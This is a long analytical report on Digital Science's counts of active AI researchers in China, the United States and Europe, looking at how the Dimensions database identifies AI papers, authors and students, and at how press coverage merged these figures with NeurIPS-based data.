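# Digital Science's count of AI researchers in China, the United States and Europe

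## What The Economist and Digital Science reported

Digital Science, a London company that sells software and data to universities, research funders and governments, estimates how many people in each country currently publish research on artificial intelligence (AI). Its count reached a wide audience in March 2026 through The Economist's article *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, published online on 25 March as *China is winning the AI talent race*. According to the article, China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, and they are younger than their Western counterparts. The article projects that by 2028, top AI researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one.

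The Economist, not Digital Science, worked out that last figure by looking at who wrote the papers at a single conference. The article therefore contains measurements of two populations, one very broad and one quite narrow, but people who repeat the numbers tend to treat them as a single finding.

### The database and the conference

Digital Science is part of Holtzbrinck, a media group that concentrates on science and education. Many researchers use Digital Science's products, including Overleaf for writing papers and Figshare for storing data. The count comes from Dimensions, its commercial database. The company's press release, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), lists the database's contents as grants, publications, clinical trials, patents and policy documents.

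Papers normally list their authors' names and institutional affiliations. An analyst can therefore count the AI researchers in each country by finding papers that deal with AI, collecting the authors' names, and using the affiliations to assign each author to a country. Digital Science defines an active AI researcher as someone whose publications indicate that they currently work on AI, including students who publish. Affiliation reflects where someone works or studies, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts toward the American total.

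The other measurement is based on the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), among the most prestigious in the field. Its reviewers reject most submissions, and analysts have for years used authors whose papers are accepted as a sample of the best people in AI. These studies call any such author a "top AI researcher." Some charts count only lead authors, who are named first on a paper and usually did most of the work.

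A hypothetical master's student in Wuhan who has published on recognising crop diseases in photographs, in an ordinary journal, could well count as an active AI researcher in Digital Science's figures, but she would not appear in the NeurIPS figures. A man who took his first degree in Shanghai and now works for Google in California, with a paper at NeurIPS, would appear in both as a researcher in America. The conference studies also record where authors took their first degrees, so he would be classed there as a Chinese-origin researcher too. An engineer who trains models at OpenAI or DeepSeek and never publishes would be missing from both.

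### Hook's report of July 2025

*DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI* (Hook, 2025), a forerunner of the March article, used Dimensions to track AI research around the world from 2000 to 2024. Daniel Hook was then chief executive of Digital Science and held research affiliations at Imperial College London and Washington University in St Louis. (Stephen Leicht has since succeeded him, and Hook is now chief scientific officer at Holtzbrinck.) DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap and capable chatbot had startled the industry in January 2025. Hook treated the chatbot's release as a sign of a larger shift. Addressing governments, he argued that AI had become a strategic asset, comparable to energy or military power, and that China was using it as one.

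Most of the report is about papers. According to Ellis's summary, the number of AI publications worldwide rose from just under 10,000 in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024. In 2024 China's output matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, and Chinese work drew more than 40% of citation attention worldwide. China was also the leading foreign collaborator of all three. Hook found that 156 Chinese institutions had each published more than 50 AI papers that year, and he contrasted this spread with Western AI research, which tends to be clustered.

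The report was briefer on people. Hook put China's active AI researchers at 30,000, with a very large population of students and postdoctoral researchers, and called the workforce young and fast-growing. So the "larger and younger" half of the story predated March 2026. Nextgov's *China's AI surge exposes America's blind spot* (2025) repeated it in September 2025, crediting Hook, as a reason to expect a continued wave of innovation.

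The 2025 report compared China with the three Western regions combined on papers, not researchers. *China Has AI Lift Off*, an account of the report on the Australian higher-education site Future Campus, gives Hook's head counts as 30,000 for China, 20,000 for the EU and 10,000 for the United States. The EU and US counts add up to 30,000, equal to China's, before including Britain. On those rounded figures, China did not yet have more AI researchers than the West combined. China may have moved ahead in the extra year of data, the rounding may hide a small lead it already had, or the counting rules may have changed. In any case, the 2025 figures cannot be cited as the source of the 2026 claim.

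Even the claim about papers changed between reports. Hook found that China had matched the combined output of the US, UK and EU. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) uses "matched" in the text but "more" in the headline. Two months later, Nextgov reported that China's output had "eclipsed" the total.

### The claims of March 2026

The main claims are set out here with the people, or papers, that each one covers.

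| Claim | Source | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined | Digital Science data, in The Economist, March 2026 | Everyone whose publications mark them as working on AI, students included |
| China has fewer AI researchers per head of population | Digital Science data, in The Economist, March 2026 | The same people, divided by population |
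| 47% of China's AI researchers are students, against about 30% in the West | Digital Science data, in The Economist, March 2026 | The same people, sorted by career stage |
| Top researchers in China could outnumber those in America two to one by 2028 | The Economist's own analysis, March 2026 | Authors of papers at NeurIPS |
| China has 30,000 active AI researchers | Hook, July 2025 | Active AI researchers, on data to 2024 |
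| China's output of AI papers matches that of the US, Britain and the EU combined | Hook, July 2025 | Papers published in 2024, not people |

"Europe" in the first claim appears to mean the European Union. Hook's report used the EU's 27 members, and the 2026 claim lists Britain separately, which fits that definition. If so, the comparison leaves out Switzerland and Norway. Switzerland has two of the continent's strongest technical universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, so the European total is somewhat smaller than a reader would expect.

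The claim that China trails in researchers per head gets much less attention than the claim that it leads in total, although both come from the same data. China has about 1.4 billion people, and the United States, the EU and Britain together have about 860 million. China would therefore need over 1.6 times as many researchers as all three combined to lead per head. If the article compares China with the three combined, China's lead in total numbers must be smaller than that. Both the total and the number per head matter for estimating how much China's research workforce could still grow.

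Digital Science does not seem to have published the March 2026 count. Its list of reports, posts and press releases includes no count of AI researchers from that month. The report it issued on 26 March, the day after the article, is about research security, the screening of researchers and partnerships for risky foreign ties. *Securing R&D Intelligence in the Age of Geopolitical AI* (2026), a Digital Science e-book from the same month, cites Hook's 2025 report on China's dominance and adds no new numbers. The only public data are those the company supplied to The Economist, which charted them up to 2025. Readers who want to know how the count works have to rely on the 2025 report and assume that the rules stayed the same.

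The e-book is a sales document. It promotes Dimensions to American federal agencies as a way to vet the people they fund and find indirect connections to institutions the agencies consider high-risk. The main reason it gives for buying is China's rise in AI research, so Digital Science has a commercial interest in the finding. That interest is a weak reason to doubt the count, since a company whose business depends on its data also has a good deal to lose from a bad number, but it is a better reason to want a written account of the 2026 method.

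### Hook on companies, The Economist on breakthroughs

The article also contains two inferences about what a larger and younger workforce will lead to, and they have different authors.

In The Economist, Hook connects future companies with the people now training in China. He had made the argument at more length in a 2025 report. In a passage quoted by Future Campus, he argued that China's head count is creating a generation of innovators and leaders who understand the technology deeply, "potentially fuelling business and innovation" on a scale no other research economy can match. In the same report, he found that the United States still had the strongest AI startup scene, with China catching up fast, so he was describing something he expected but had not yet observed.

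The sentence about breakthroughs is The Economist's own, and Hook made only the claim about companies. The two could be confused because his remark and his company's data appear in the same article. The two inferences need different evidence. Testing Hook's would require data on who founds AI companies, where they found them, and whether former students end up in them. The magazine's inference depends on whether adding researchers to a field produces more important discoveries, which is an old question in the economics of science and has little to do with startups.

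### How the claims run together

The Economist's own two-sentence summary of the audio edition already merges the two analyses. The first sentence compares the numbers of active researchers without naming Digital Science. The second reads: "Our analysis shows that China’s lead over the West is set to expand." The magazine's own analysis is the one based on NeurIPS, so the growing lead is among conference authors, but a listener will naturally assume that it is the lead in active researchers.

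On Hook's rounded figures for 2025, China already had three times as many active AI researchers as the United States. If the article's projection of "two to one by 2028" referred to the same people, China's advantage would have to shrink by a third, which is the opposite of what the article argues. The projection makes sense only for the much smaller group at the conference, where China started from a weaker position.

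*China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, a retelling in the London business newspaper City AM, mixes the two datasets throughout. It first reports that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China, then gives the count of active researchers, correctly credited to Digital Science. Next it says that nearly 70% of "researchers who completed undergraduate degrees in China" remained there, without explaining that this figure covers NeurIPS authors, not Chinese AI graduates in general. A few lines later it reports that nearly half of the country's AI workforce is still in education, without crediting that figure to Digital Science. The article ends with China's share of the world's top researchers, which comes from the conference data. Each number fairly reflects something in the original, but a reader who combined them might well conclude that half of China's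 top researchers are students, or that 70% of everyone who studies AI in China stays.

This kind of slippage predates the article. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported some years ago that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade and that most of them lived abroad. The figures came from Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studies China's economy, who had looked at NeurIPS authors. The tenfold growth was in the number of Chinese authors at that one conference, which is a poor measure of how many people in China were working on AI at the time.

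In July 2026 two charts circulated widely on the Chinese internet, and many people took them as proof that China had overtaken America in AI altogether. The first shows China passing the United States as the leading workplace of top AI researchers. In *全球AI人才数据图引发热议* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Xi Chunying accepted that trend as real but rejected the conclusion. Xi objected that the chart is based on the affiliations of lead authors at NeurIPS, so it does not cover all of a country's AI researchers, let alone its overall strength in AI.

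The second chart, from MacroPolo, shows that 47% of the world's top AI researchers, wherever they now work, took their first degree in China. This is easy to confuse with Digital Science's finding that 47% of China's active AI researchers, meaning those who publish on AI there, are students. The two figures measure different things and match only by coincidence.

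## How Digital Science counts AI researchers

To count AI researchers from the papers in Dimensions, an analyst has to decide which papers are about AI, which of them share an author, which country each author works in, and how much and how recently someone must have published to count as active. Digital Science has described in some detail how Dimensions handles papers, names and institutions. But Ellis's press release doesn't give Hook's rules for identifying AI papers or active researchers, and neither do the accounts in Times Higher Education and Future Campus.

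### Which papers are about AI

Digital Science designed Dimensions to leave out as little as possible. *A Guide to the Dimensions Data Approach* (Bode, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), which Hook co-wrote, describes a database of 137 million publications built around records from Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit the details of what they publish. The company leaves it to users to judge which journals are worth including, so a researcher can be counted for publishing in a very obscure journal.

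Dimensions uses machine-learning models to class each paper by its content. Older databases usually classed a paper by the subject of its journal, so an AI paper in a medical journal would be classed under medicine. The main scheme in Dimensions is the Fields of Research system from Australia and New Zealand. Dimensions applies its top two levels, which contain 22 broad divisions and 171 narrower groups. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are separate groups. An analyst can use only those two or add neighbouring groups that use a lot of AI.

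The choice makes a large difference. In *Research on artificial intelligence*, an earlier analysis for Digital Science, Draux counted the two obvious groups plus four applied ones: bioinformatics and computational biology, numerical and computational mathematics, theoretical and computational chemistry, and cognitive and computational psychology. On that definition, China alone published nearly 60,000 AI papers in 2023. Hook's total for the whole world in 2024 was 60,000. He put China level with the United States, Britain and the EU combined, so China's part of that total can't have been much more than half. Draux's definition therefore gives roughly twice as many Chinese AI papers as Hook's, or more, from the same company's database. Some of the extra authors are presumably people like chemists who simulate molecules and don't think of themselves as working in AI.

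The totals in Draux's article are hard to reconcile even with each other. In one chart, American institutions have over 772,000 AI papers across roughly a decade, or 30% of the world's output, while China has 465,000, or 18%. The American total would average at least 64,000 papers a year, yet in another chart China leads the world in 2023 with nearly 60,000 papers and the United States is third. The two charts must count papers differently, and Draux does not explain how.

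An analyst can also search for words instead of using the classification. Bode and colleagues report that a search for CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, finds about 60,000 publications in titles and abstracts but more than 287,000 in full texts. A search for "machine learning" would probably show a similar gap, since papers in so many fields now mention it somewhere. Hook's total is small enough to suggest that he used a strict rule and counted mostly people whose papers are centrally about AI. A looser rule would raise every country's total, but not necessarily by the same proportion, because countries differ in how much chemistry or biology they do.

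### Which papers belong to the same person

Different researchers can share a name, and one researcher's name can appear in several forms. According to the help pages for Dimensions, its software compares name variants, affiliations, topics, journals, co-authors, years of activity and any existing identifiers, then groups papers that seem to be by the same person into an author profile. It also uses information from ORCID, a public register in which researchers list their own work. If there is any doubt, the software keeps profiles separate. Bode and colleagues defend this by arguing that crediting someone with another person's papers harms users' trust more than showing an incomplete record.

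That policy is sensible for a university looking up its own professors, but it can inflate a head count, because a person with three profiles can count as three people. Mistakenly merging two people into one profile removes one of them from the count.

In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) measured both kinds of error. Porter works for Digital Science, and Hook reviewed the paper internally. Porter compared the publication records that 30 research institutions keep on their own staff with the author profiles in Dimensions and in OpenAlex, a free rival. Among the researchers who could be matched to Dimensions, 19.6% were split across more than one profile. The institutions' records confirmed 69.6% of the papers that Dimensions credited to these researchers. Another 26.7% did not appear in the institution's records, which could mean that Dimensions had the wrong author or that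 the institution had never logged the paper. Porter has not determined how many papers each explanation accounts for and calls for a manual audit to find out.

Merging looks much rarer. Hardly anyone works at more than 40 institutions in a career, so a profile listing that many probably combines several people. Porter found 4,166 such profiles in Dimensions and 137,947 in OpenAlex. Another test used 80,256 researchers for whom ORCID and OpenAlex listed the same number of papers. Dimensions gave the same number for 77.2% of them, a higher one for 12.9% and a lower one for 9.9%. If Dimensions often merged people, higher counts would be much more common than lower ones, but they were only slightly more common.

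These results may make Dimensions look slightly better than it is. The institutional records come from Symplectic Elements, another Digital Science product, and staff at some institutions can claim papers through their Dimensions profiles. The benchmark is therefore not fully independent of Dimensions. Porter discloses this and has published the code. The tests also cover only journal articles, whereas AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

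If the 19.6% split rate applied in China, and every spare profile counted as a person, Hook's total of 30,000 profiles would belong to about 25,000 people, or somewhat fewer if some of them had three. The real inflation is probably smaller. A spare profile adds to the number of active AI researchers only if it contains recent AI papers, and a fragment from an old job may contain none. Porter also looked at new papers that OpenAlex had credited to researchers with well-established profiles. Dimensions gave 96% of them to the same researcher, so it evidently seldom starts a second profile for someone who already has a good one.

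The count may also miss newcomers. OpenAlex gives every author of every paper an identifier, and 56.3% of its identifiers have only one journal article attached. In Dimensions the share is 16.7%. Some of OpenAlex's one-paper identifiers belong to people whose work is split across several identifiers, but the gap is so wide that Dimensions must leave many real one-paper authors without a profile. According to its help pages, some publications match no profile. If Hook counted profiles, a student with a first paper could easily be missing. That would lower the count, probably most in countries where a large share of researchers are students, as in China.

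### Chinese names

Porter's sample includes no Chinese universities. Of its 30 institutions, 28 are in mostly English-speaking research systems, and Porter warns against extending the results to places where names work differently. This matters when comparing countries because common names cluster by country, so errors that cluster around those names do not cancel out in a national total the way random errors tend to.

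*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why Chinese authors are hard to tell apart by name. The hundred most common family names cover about 87% of the population, and people generally have no middle name. International journals also print the names in pinyin, the standard spelling in Roman letters, so authors called 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become Wang Wei.

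To see how much this matters, She and colleagues ran the same kind of matching program twice on 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals, once with the original Chinese text and once with names in pinyin and titles and abstracts in English translation. The first run found 106,411 people and the second 99,222, about 7% fewer. Two native speakers also checked 80 pairs of names by hand, and the program matched their answers almost as accurately with pinyin as with characters. The test was small, but it suggests that good matching can recover much of the information lost in romanisation.

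Bad matching can produce very large errors. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study based on OpenAlex, mentions an author profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. That is more than one person could write, so the profile almost certainly combines the work of many people with the same name.

Shared names could well make Dimensions' total for China too high. The program that She and colleagues used treats two authors with the same name as one person if it finds a single link, such as a shared co-author or a similar affiliation. Dimensions instead keeps profiles separate when it is unclear whether they belong to the same person, which is harder to tell for "Wang Wei" than for "Daniel Hook." Some researchers therefore probably have more than one profile, which would raise the Chinese total. Papers that match no profile would lower it, as would any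 profiles that wrongly combine different people.

Porter's study gives some indication of how badly matching can go when names are easily confused, but it doesn't measure the effect on a head count. For 1.3% of the researchers, two profiles matched to the same person appeared on one paper, usually because a co-author had the same surname. Porter excluded these researchers from the main results and examined them separately. Their institutions' records confirmed only 54.5% of the papers that Dimensions credited to them. Neither the size nor the direction of the error in China's total will be known until someone runs the same tests on Chinese universities.

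### Which country a researcher works in

Authors write the name of the same institution in many ways, sometimes hundreds, so Digital Science maintains a curated list of institutions and their locations. The list had more than 109,000 institutions in 2023. When Dimensions matches an affiliation to an institution on the list, it also identifies the country. The main weakness is missing data. Bode and colleagues single out authors' affiliations as the most notable gap in the records Dimensions starts from. An author whose papers carry no usable affiliation can be left out of the national totals.

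Some authors have more than one affiliation, such as a chair in Munich and a visiting post in Shenzhen. If an analyst counts these authors in both countries, the national totals add up to more people than exist. Counting only the first institution listed avoids this, as does counting half a person in each country, but each method gives different national totals. Ellis's release does not give Hook's rule. If he counted people in both places, part-time posts at Chinese universities would raise China's total, and Western posts held by people who mainly work in China would raise the West's. Porter's tests do not measure either effect.

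A clerical fault can also place people with only one employer in two countries. Some publishers' records attach every institution on a paper to every author. If four people in Wuhan and one at Stanford write a paper together, the faulty record places all five in both China and the United States, which could add four people to the American total and one to the Chinese total. Porter found this fault common enough to distort the results and removed such records before counting institutions per author, but does not report how often it occurs.

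If similar faults survived in Hook's data, they would often link China with the West, since the two collaborate so much. They would probably make China's lead look smaller than it is, because the same number of false entries adds proportionally more to a total of 10,000 than to one of 30,000.

### Who is active, and who never publishes

The loosest definition of an active AI researcher would be anyone named as an author on an AI paper in the past year. Hook's totals suggest that he used a stricter one. Suppose, for illustration, that China produced 25,000 of the world's 60,000 AI papers in 2024, with an average of four authors in China on each. Those papers would have 100,000 author places, and 30,000 people would have to average more than three AI papers each that year to fill them. Busy professors publish that many, but most students don't. Either Hook required more than one paper, or many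 authors had no profile in Dimensions. In both cases the number of people in China who publish anything on AI is probably well above 30,000, and the other totals are probably too low for the same reason.

The comparison between countries also depends on the period covered. A long period includes people who have since left the field, which favors countries where AI research grew early. A short period favors countries where many researchers are new to the field, unless researchers need several papers to be counted, which excludes the newest.

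Researchers who never publish are missing under any of these rules. Draux found that companies had been producing more AI papers than government bodies since 2021, although universities remained the largest source. But companies have a reason to keep their best methods secret, and an engineer at a leading laboratory can go years without publishing a paper. Leaving out these researchers lowers every country's total. It probably lowers America's by the largest proportion, because so many of the leading AI companies are there and its count of published researchers is small to begin with. If each country had 5,000 unpublished researchers, adding them would raise the American figure by half and the Chinese one by a sixth. The real numbers have to come from other data, such as employment records.

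Hook's totals give the EU twice as many active AI researchers as the United States, which few people in the industry would guess. Hook himself says that the EU struggles to turn research into applications. Counting people who publish may help to explain the EU's lead, because a university group that publishes steadily can count for more than a much better-funded company laboratory.

### What the 2025 totals can support

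In Hook's rounded figures, China has as many AI researchers as the EU and the United States combined. The March 2026 claim could have been true in 2024 only if China's unrounded lead over the two combined was larger than Britain's total number of AI researchers. If Hook rounded to the nearest thousand, that lead could be at most 1,500, and it is implausible that Britain had fewer AI researchers than that. If he rounded to the nearest 5,000, the lead could be as large as 7,500, and the claim could have been true.

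Another year of growth is at least as good an explanation. If Britain had 3,000 active AI researchers, again an invented figure, the Western total would be 33,000. China's total would have to grow by just over 10% to pass it if Western numbers did not change, and by about 16% if they grew by 5%. On Draux's broad definition, China's annual output of AI papers rose from around 13,000 in 2012 to nearly 60,000 in 2023, an average of roughly 15% a year. The number of researchers may not have grown as fast as the number of papers, but if it grew at a similar rate, China could plausibly have moved ahead in 2025. The totals behind The Economist's chart would show which explanation is right.

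Software changes could also affect the totals. Dimensions revises its author profiles continuously, and Digital Science's *Who wrote what?*, an online seminar by Porter, covers a forthcoming update to how Dimensions matches authors. After such an update, a country's count could rise or fall even if no one had entered or left the field. A fair comparison over time requires counting every year with the same version of the database, but the July 2025 total and a later one may come from different versions.

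Dividing Hook's totals by population gives a very different ranking. The populations here are round numbers.

| | Active AI researchers (Hook, 2025) | Population | Researchers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30,000 | 1.4 billion | 21 |
| United States | 10,000 | 340 million | 29 |
| European Union | 20,000 | 450 million | 44 |

China would need about 41,000 active AI researchers to match the American rate per head and about 62,000 to match the European one. It leads in total numbers because of its larger population. The claim in Ellis's release that China's talent pool "dwarfs its rivals" is reasonable for the United States but exaggerated for the EU, whose total is two-thirds of China's and whose rate per head is twice as high.

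The EU would still have more AI researchers per head than China even if the totals were very coarsely rounded. If the true totals were 15,000 for the EU and 35,000 for China, the EU would have 33 researchers per million people to China's 25. The American lead is less certain, since a true total of 5,000 would put the United States at only 15 per million. China is unlikely to be ahead of the United States, though, because the newer data in The Economist also showed China behind the West per head, and counting researchers at American companies who do not publish would widen the gap.

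### The company's interest in the result

Digital Science uses Hook's findings in an e-book to promote Dimensions to American agencies. Among other things, it offers the agencies "verified institutional affiliations across time" for individual researchers.

Porter's paper is more cautious about the same product. It treats national trends as the use least affected by mistakes in individual records. Vetting unfamiliar researchers for security purposes is among the most demanding uses, because the reviewer cannot recognise their work and an unnoticed merged profile can have serious consequences. Porter estimates that checking the data for such tasks takes about three times the effort given in the study's central estimate. So the company is using a national count, to which its data are fairly well suited, to sell a service that needs far more checking.

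A large Chinese total helps that sale. This interest could have influenced the rules that Ellis's release leaves out, which cover what counts as AI, how many papers make someone active, and where to put people with two employers, but there is no sign that it did. Digital Science also published Draux's article, which showed the United States well ahead of China in AI papers over the whole decade, and let Porter publish error rates for its database.

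## The younger Chinese workforce

Students make up 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% of the West's, according to Digital Science data that The Economist published in March 2026.

These shares describe whole workforces, so they don't show who works with whom. A university laboratory in Hangzhou may not have more students than one in Boston. China's share could be higher because more of its published research comes from universities, where the students are. The shares also leave out people who never publish. Nearly all of them have presumably finished their studies, so counting them would lower the student share, probably most in America.

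"Younger" is a loose term here, because databases of papers rarely include birth dates. The finding is about researchers' career stage.

### How a database recognises a student

Papers seldom show which authors are students, so analysts usually guess from academic age, the number of years since a person's first publication. Digital Science does not seem to have explained how it identified the students, but it most likely used academic age, which its Dimensions database already calculates for customers. Digital Science's *Women's first publications in decline after decades of growth* also used first publications in the database to study people at the start of their careers.

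The date of first publication is a reasonable rough guide to seniority. *Evolution of Research Method Usage Across the Academic Careers* (2026) cites a test on professors in Quebec in which it worked better than the year of the doctorate. Identifying students this way is harder because the result depends heavily on the cutoff. *Task specialization across research careers* classes people as junior for the first five years after their first paper. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) starts the early-career stage in the fifth publishing year, which leaves the first four as a kind of apprenticeship. If Digital Science used a similar cutoff, its "students" would include postdocs and company engineers who had just begun to publish, but would exclude a doctoral student who first published as an undergraduate six years ago.

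Gaps in publication data tend to make researchers look more junior than they are. *HelioIndex* (2025), a directory of solar physicists, classes 62.8% of them as early-career, but warns that missing publications raise that figure and lower the number of senior researchers. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) compared the real ages of 20,596 Polish researchers with ages estimated from their first publications. The median real age was 45 and the median estimate was 41. The estimates used only papers in Scopus, an international database, so earlier work in Polish journals may explain part of the gap.

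Something similar could easily happen in China. A professor in Chengdu whose early papers appeared in Chinese journals missing from Dimensions would look like a newcomer. So would the second half of a split profile, since it begins with a later paper. Merged profiles have the opposite effect, because a student called Wang Wei who shares a profile with an older Wang Wei is given the older man's start date. Splits are probably more common than merges with Chinese names, so these errors may well make China's workforce look somewhat younger than it is.

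If Digital Science measured careers from a person's first AI paper rather than their first paper of any kind, experienced researchers who moved into AI from other fields would also count as students. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports on similar moves into computer science as a whole. Among authors who posted their first computer science paper to the preprint server arXiv in 2024, 26,104 had already published in other fields, about 40% of them in life sciences and medicine and 35% in engineering. Others seemed new because they had no earlier arXiv papers, but more than two-fifths of those the study could trace in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, already had publications there.

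### The count without students

Applying the student shares to Hook's totals, as Future Campus reported them, gives the following.

| | All active AI researchers | Student share | Students | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30,000 | 47% | 14,100 | 15,900 |
| United States and EU | 30,000 | about 30% | 9,000 | 21,000 |

China has about as many AI researchers as the United States and the EU when students are counted, and far fewer when they are not. This comparison combines heavily rounded totals from data to 2024 with student shares from newer data, which The Economist charted up to 2025. But if two workforces are the same size, the one with the smaller share of students has more people who aren't students, so the order doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

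China has 53 non-students for every 100 researchers and the West has 70, so China has more non-students only if its total is more than about 1.32 times the West's (70 divided by 53). Under the March 2026 claim, the ratio is somewhere above 1. If China's total is 5% larger, for example, it still has about 20% fewer researchers who have finished their studies.

A ratio of 1.32 would be hard to reach in a year. If we use the earlier invented figure of 3,000 for Britain, the Western total is 33,000, so China would need about 43,600 researchers, 45% more than Hook gave it. The West very probably still had more non-student AI researchers when The Economist wrote that China had more researchers, unless Digital Science changed its counting rules or Hook's rounding hid a very large lead.

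Misclassified students are unlikely to account for the West's combined lead in non-student researchers. On the totals in the table, 5,100 of China's 14,100 students, or 36%, would have to have finished studying already, with no such mistakes in the Western count. If the 30% student share holds for the United States alone, it has about 7,000 non-student researchers, less than half of China's number.

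Whether the count should exclude students depends on its purpose. Doctoral students do a lot of the coding and experiments in AI, so a total without them understates how much research a country can do this year. But that total is a better guide to how many people can supervise others or run a large project.

### Whether the students stay in research

Hook sees the students as a source of future researchers. In Ellis's press release, he calls China's AI workforce "uniquely positioned for long-term innovation", a claim that depends on a good share of today's students becoming senior researchers.

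DeepSeek is the obvious example in his favour. In an interview quoted in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the team as recent graduates of top universities and some doctoral candidates in their fourth or fifth year. They were young but already had research experience. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* reports an analysis by Hoover, an American think tank, of the 31 people who contributed to all five of the DeepSeek papers it examined. They averaged 1,554 citations and an h-index of 13.5, meaning that a typical member had roughly 13 papers cited at least 13 times each. But DeepSeek could choose among the best graduates in the country, so its staff are poor evidence about the average master's student who has published a paper.

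The less hopeful reading is that many of these students publish because they have to and then leave research. Chinese universities have commonly required doctoral students to publish before graduating, including those who may not want a research career. In 2020 the education ministry advised universities against requiring papers in internationally indexed journals, but departments still differ in what they require.

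Hook's totals probably leave out many people with only one paper, which reduces that problem somewhat. A study described in Elsevier's *Is the researcher population really getting older?* used a much stricter rule, counting people as active only if they had at least three years of publishing activity. Applying that rule to both sides would remove most people who wrote a single paper for a degree and show whether China's student share remains high.

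Direct evidence on how many Chinese AI students continue in research is lacking, and the nearest substitutes come from other populations. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) tracked junior first authors in one body of medical research. About 15% of the 2013 group published again the following year, and by 2019 the figure had fallen to about 8%. The paper suggests that the average quality of this research fell as its volume rose. AI papers have multiplied too, so AI may follow a similar pattern, but the comparison is limited because many clinicians write one paper and then return to treating patients.

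*Behind the Paper Explosion* compares 158,870 first-time computer science authors who had an established co-author with 15,331 whose whole team was new. Those with an established co-author did better on all three measures of staying in research, including whether they published again. Most students write with a supervisor, which would put them in the first group. The comparison doesn't prove that supervisors keep people in research, though, since stronger students may be more likely to join established groups.

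The pipeline argument depends on how many students stay in research. In the table, the West has 5,100 more non-students than China. Suppose that students spend four years in the count, that new ones replace them in equal numbers, and that nobody retires. If half of the students on each side stay on as researchers, China gains 7,050 non-students every four years and the West gains 4,500, so China catches up in eight years. If a quarter stay on, it takes sixteen.

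China has so many students that it could gain ground on the West even if they dropped out more often than Western ones. It would do so as long as they stayed in research at more than about 64% of the Western rate (9,000 divided by 14,100). If half of Western students stayed, for example, China would need just under a third of its own to stay. Below that level, the West's lead in non-students would grow, however many young authors China had. Which of the two readings is right therefore depends on the share of students who stay in each place. Digital Science could probably estimate this from its own profiles by checking how many students from 2018 or 2019 were still publishing in 2025.

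Even that number would need careful interpretation. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024), which follows scientists in 38 mostly rich countries, treats anyone who stops publishing as having left science. In AI, that would include a graduate who joins a company and spends the next decade building models without publishing. That graduate would drop out of the count of active researchers, even though their career would support Hook's argument about companies.

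### What feeds the pipeline

About 40% of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the Western proportion, according to City AM, citing The Economist's article. Index.vn's *China's AI edge aided by a large STEM workforce* gives the same 40% for science and engineering graduates in 2022 and puts their number at about 1.6 million, which implies only 4 million graduates in total. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* cites a projection of 12.22 million graduates for 2025. Growth between 2022 and 2025 can't account for a gap that large. The 40% probably covers bachelor's degrees, while the larger total includes shorter vocational courses. Multiplying 12.22 million by 40% would therefore give far too many scientists and engineers.

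The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) finds that China awards more AI-relevant degrees than the United States, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers are growing faster. Few of these graduates will ever do AI research. The doctorates matter more here because doctoral students are far more likely to publish.

Chinese policy has pushed in this direction for years. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a 2020 scheme gave priority to elite students in science and engineering, according to a brief from the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2025). The education ministry has the final say over which degrees public universities offer, so it can expand a subject quickly. By March 2024 China had about 2,000 AI degree programmes. Most were presumably quite new, since Ruihan Huang of MacroPolo told MIT Technology Review (2024) that such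 programmes had expanded dramatically over the previous three years. The figure is now more than two years old.

Someone who began a four-year AI degree in 2021 graduated in 2025, the last year in The Economist's chart. Most students on the new programmes therefore hadn't reached a doctorate by then, and many hadn't published anything. As they publish, they will add to China's total and probably to its student share. They will add to the number of non-students only several years later.

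Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, writes in *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* (Packer and Huang, 2025) that many top universities have enlarged their AI intakes without a proportional increase in staff, research money or laboratories. In the same article, Ruibin Bai, who leads an AI research group at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, describes "a dramatic expansion in the staff recruitment". Both can be right if universities hired many staff but student numbers grew faster. Each new student would then get less of a supervisor's time, and some who might have stayed in research with better guidance would probably leave.

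## Other counts of AI papers and AI workers

Estimates of the number of AI papers published worldwide in 2024 range from about 15,000 to more than 950,000. Digital Science's total of 60,000 is near the low end. Counts of people working in AI also vary widely. Two prominent ones from 2026 put the United States first, which seems to contradict what The Economist reported.

### Broad and narrow definitions of AI

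*AI for Science 2025* gives the largest total, 954,500 papers worldwide in 2024, up from 308,900 in 2015, according to China Daily (2025). Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science produced this white paper with Nature Research Intelligence, part of the publisher Springer Nature. China published 273,900 of the 2024 papers, or 29%, according to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). That is more than eleven times the 23,695 Chinese papers that Hook found in Dimensions for the same year, though Hook's figure was a larger share of his world total, roughly 40%.

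The main reason is probably that each count defines AI differently. The white paper is largely about AI as a tool for other sciences, and Jiemian's *New white paper maps 7 research fields, 28 directions in scientific AI* (2025) describes the white paper's count as covering work on both AI and "scientific AI". A biologist who uses a neural network to sort pictures of cells would probably be counted there but not in Hook's total.

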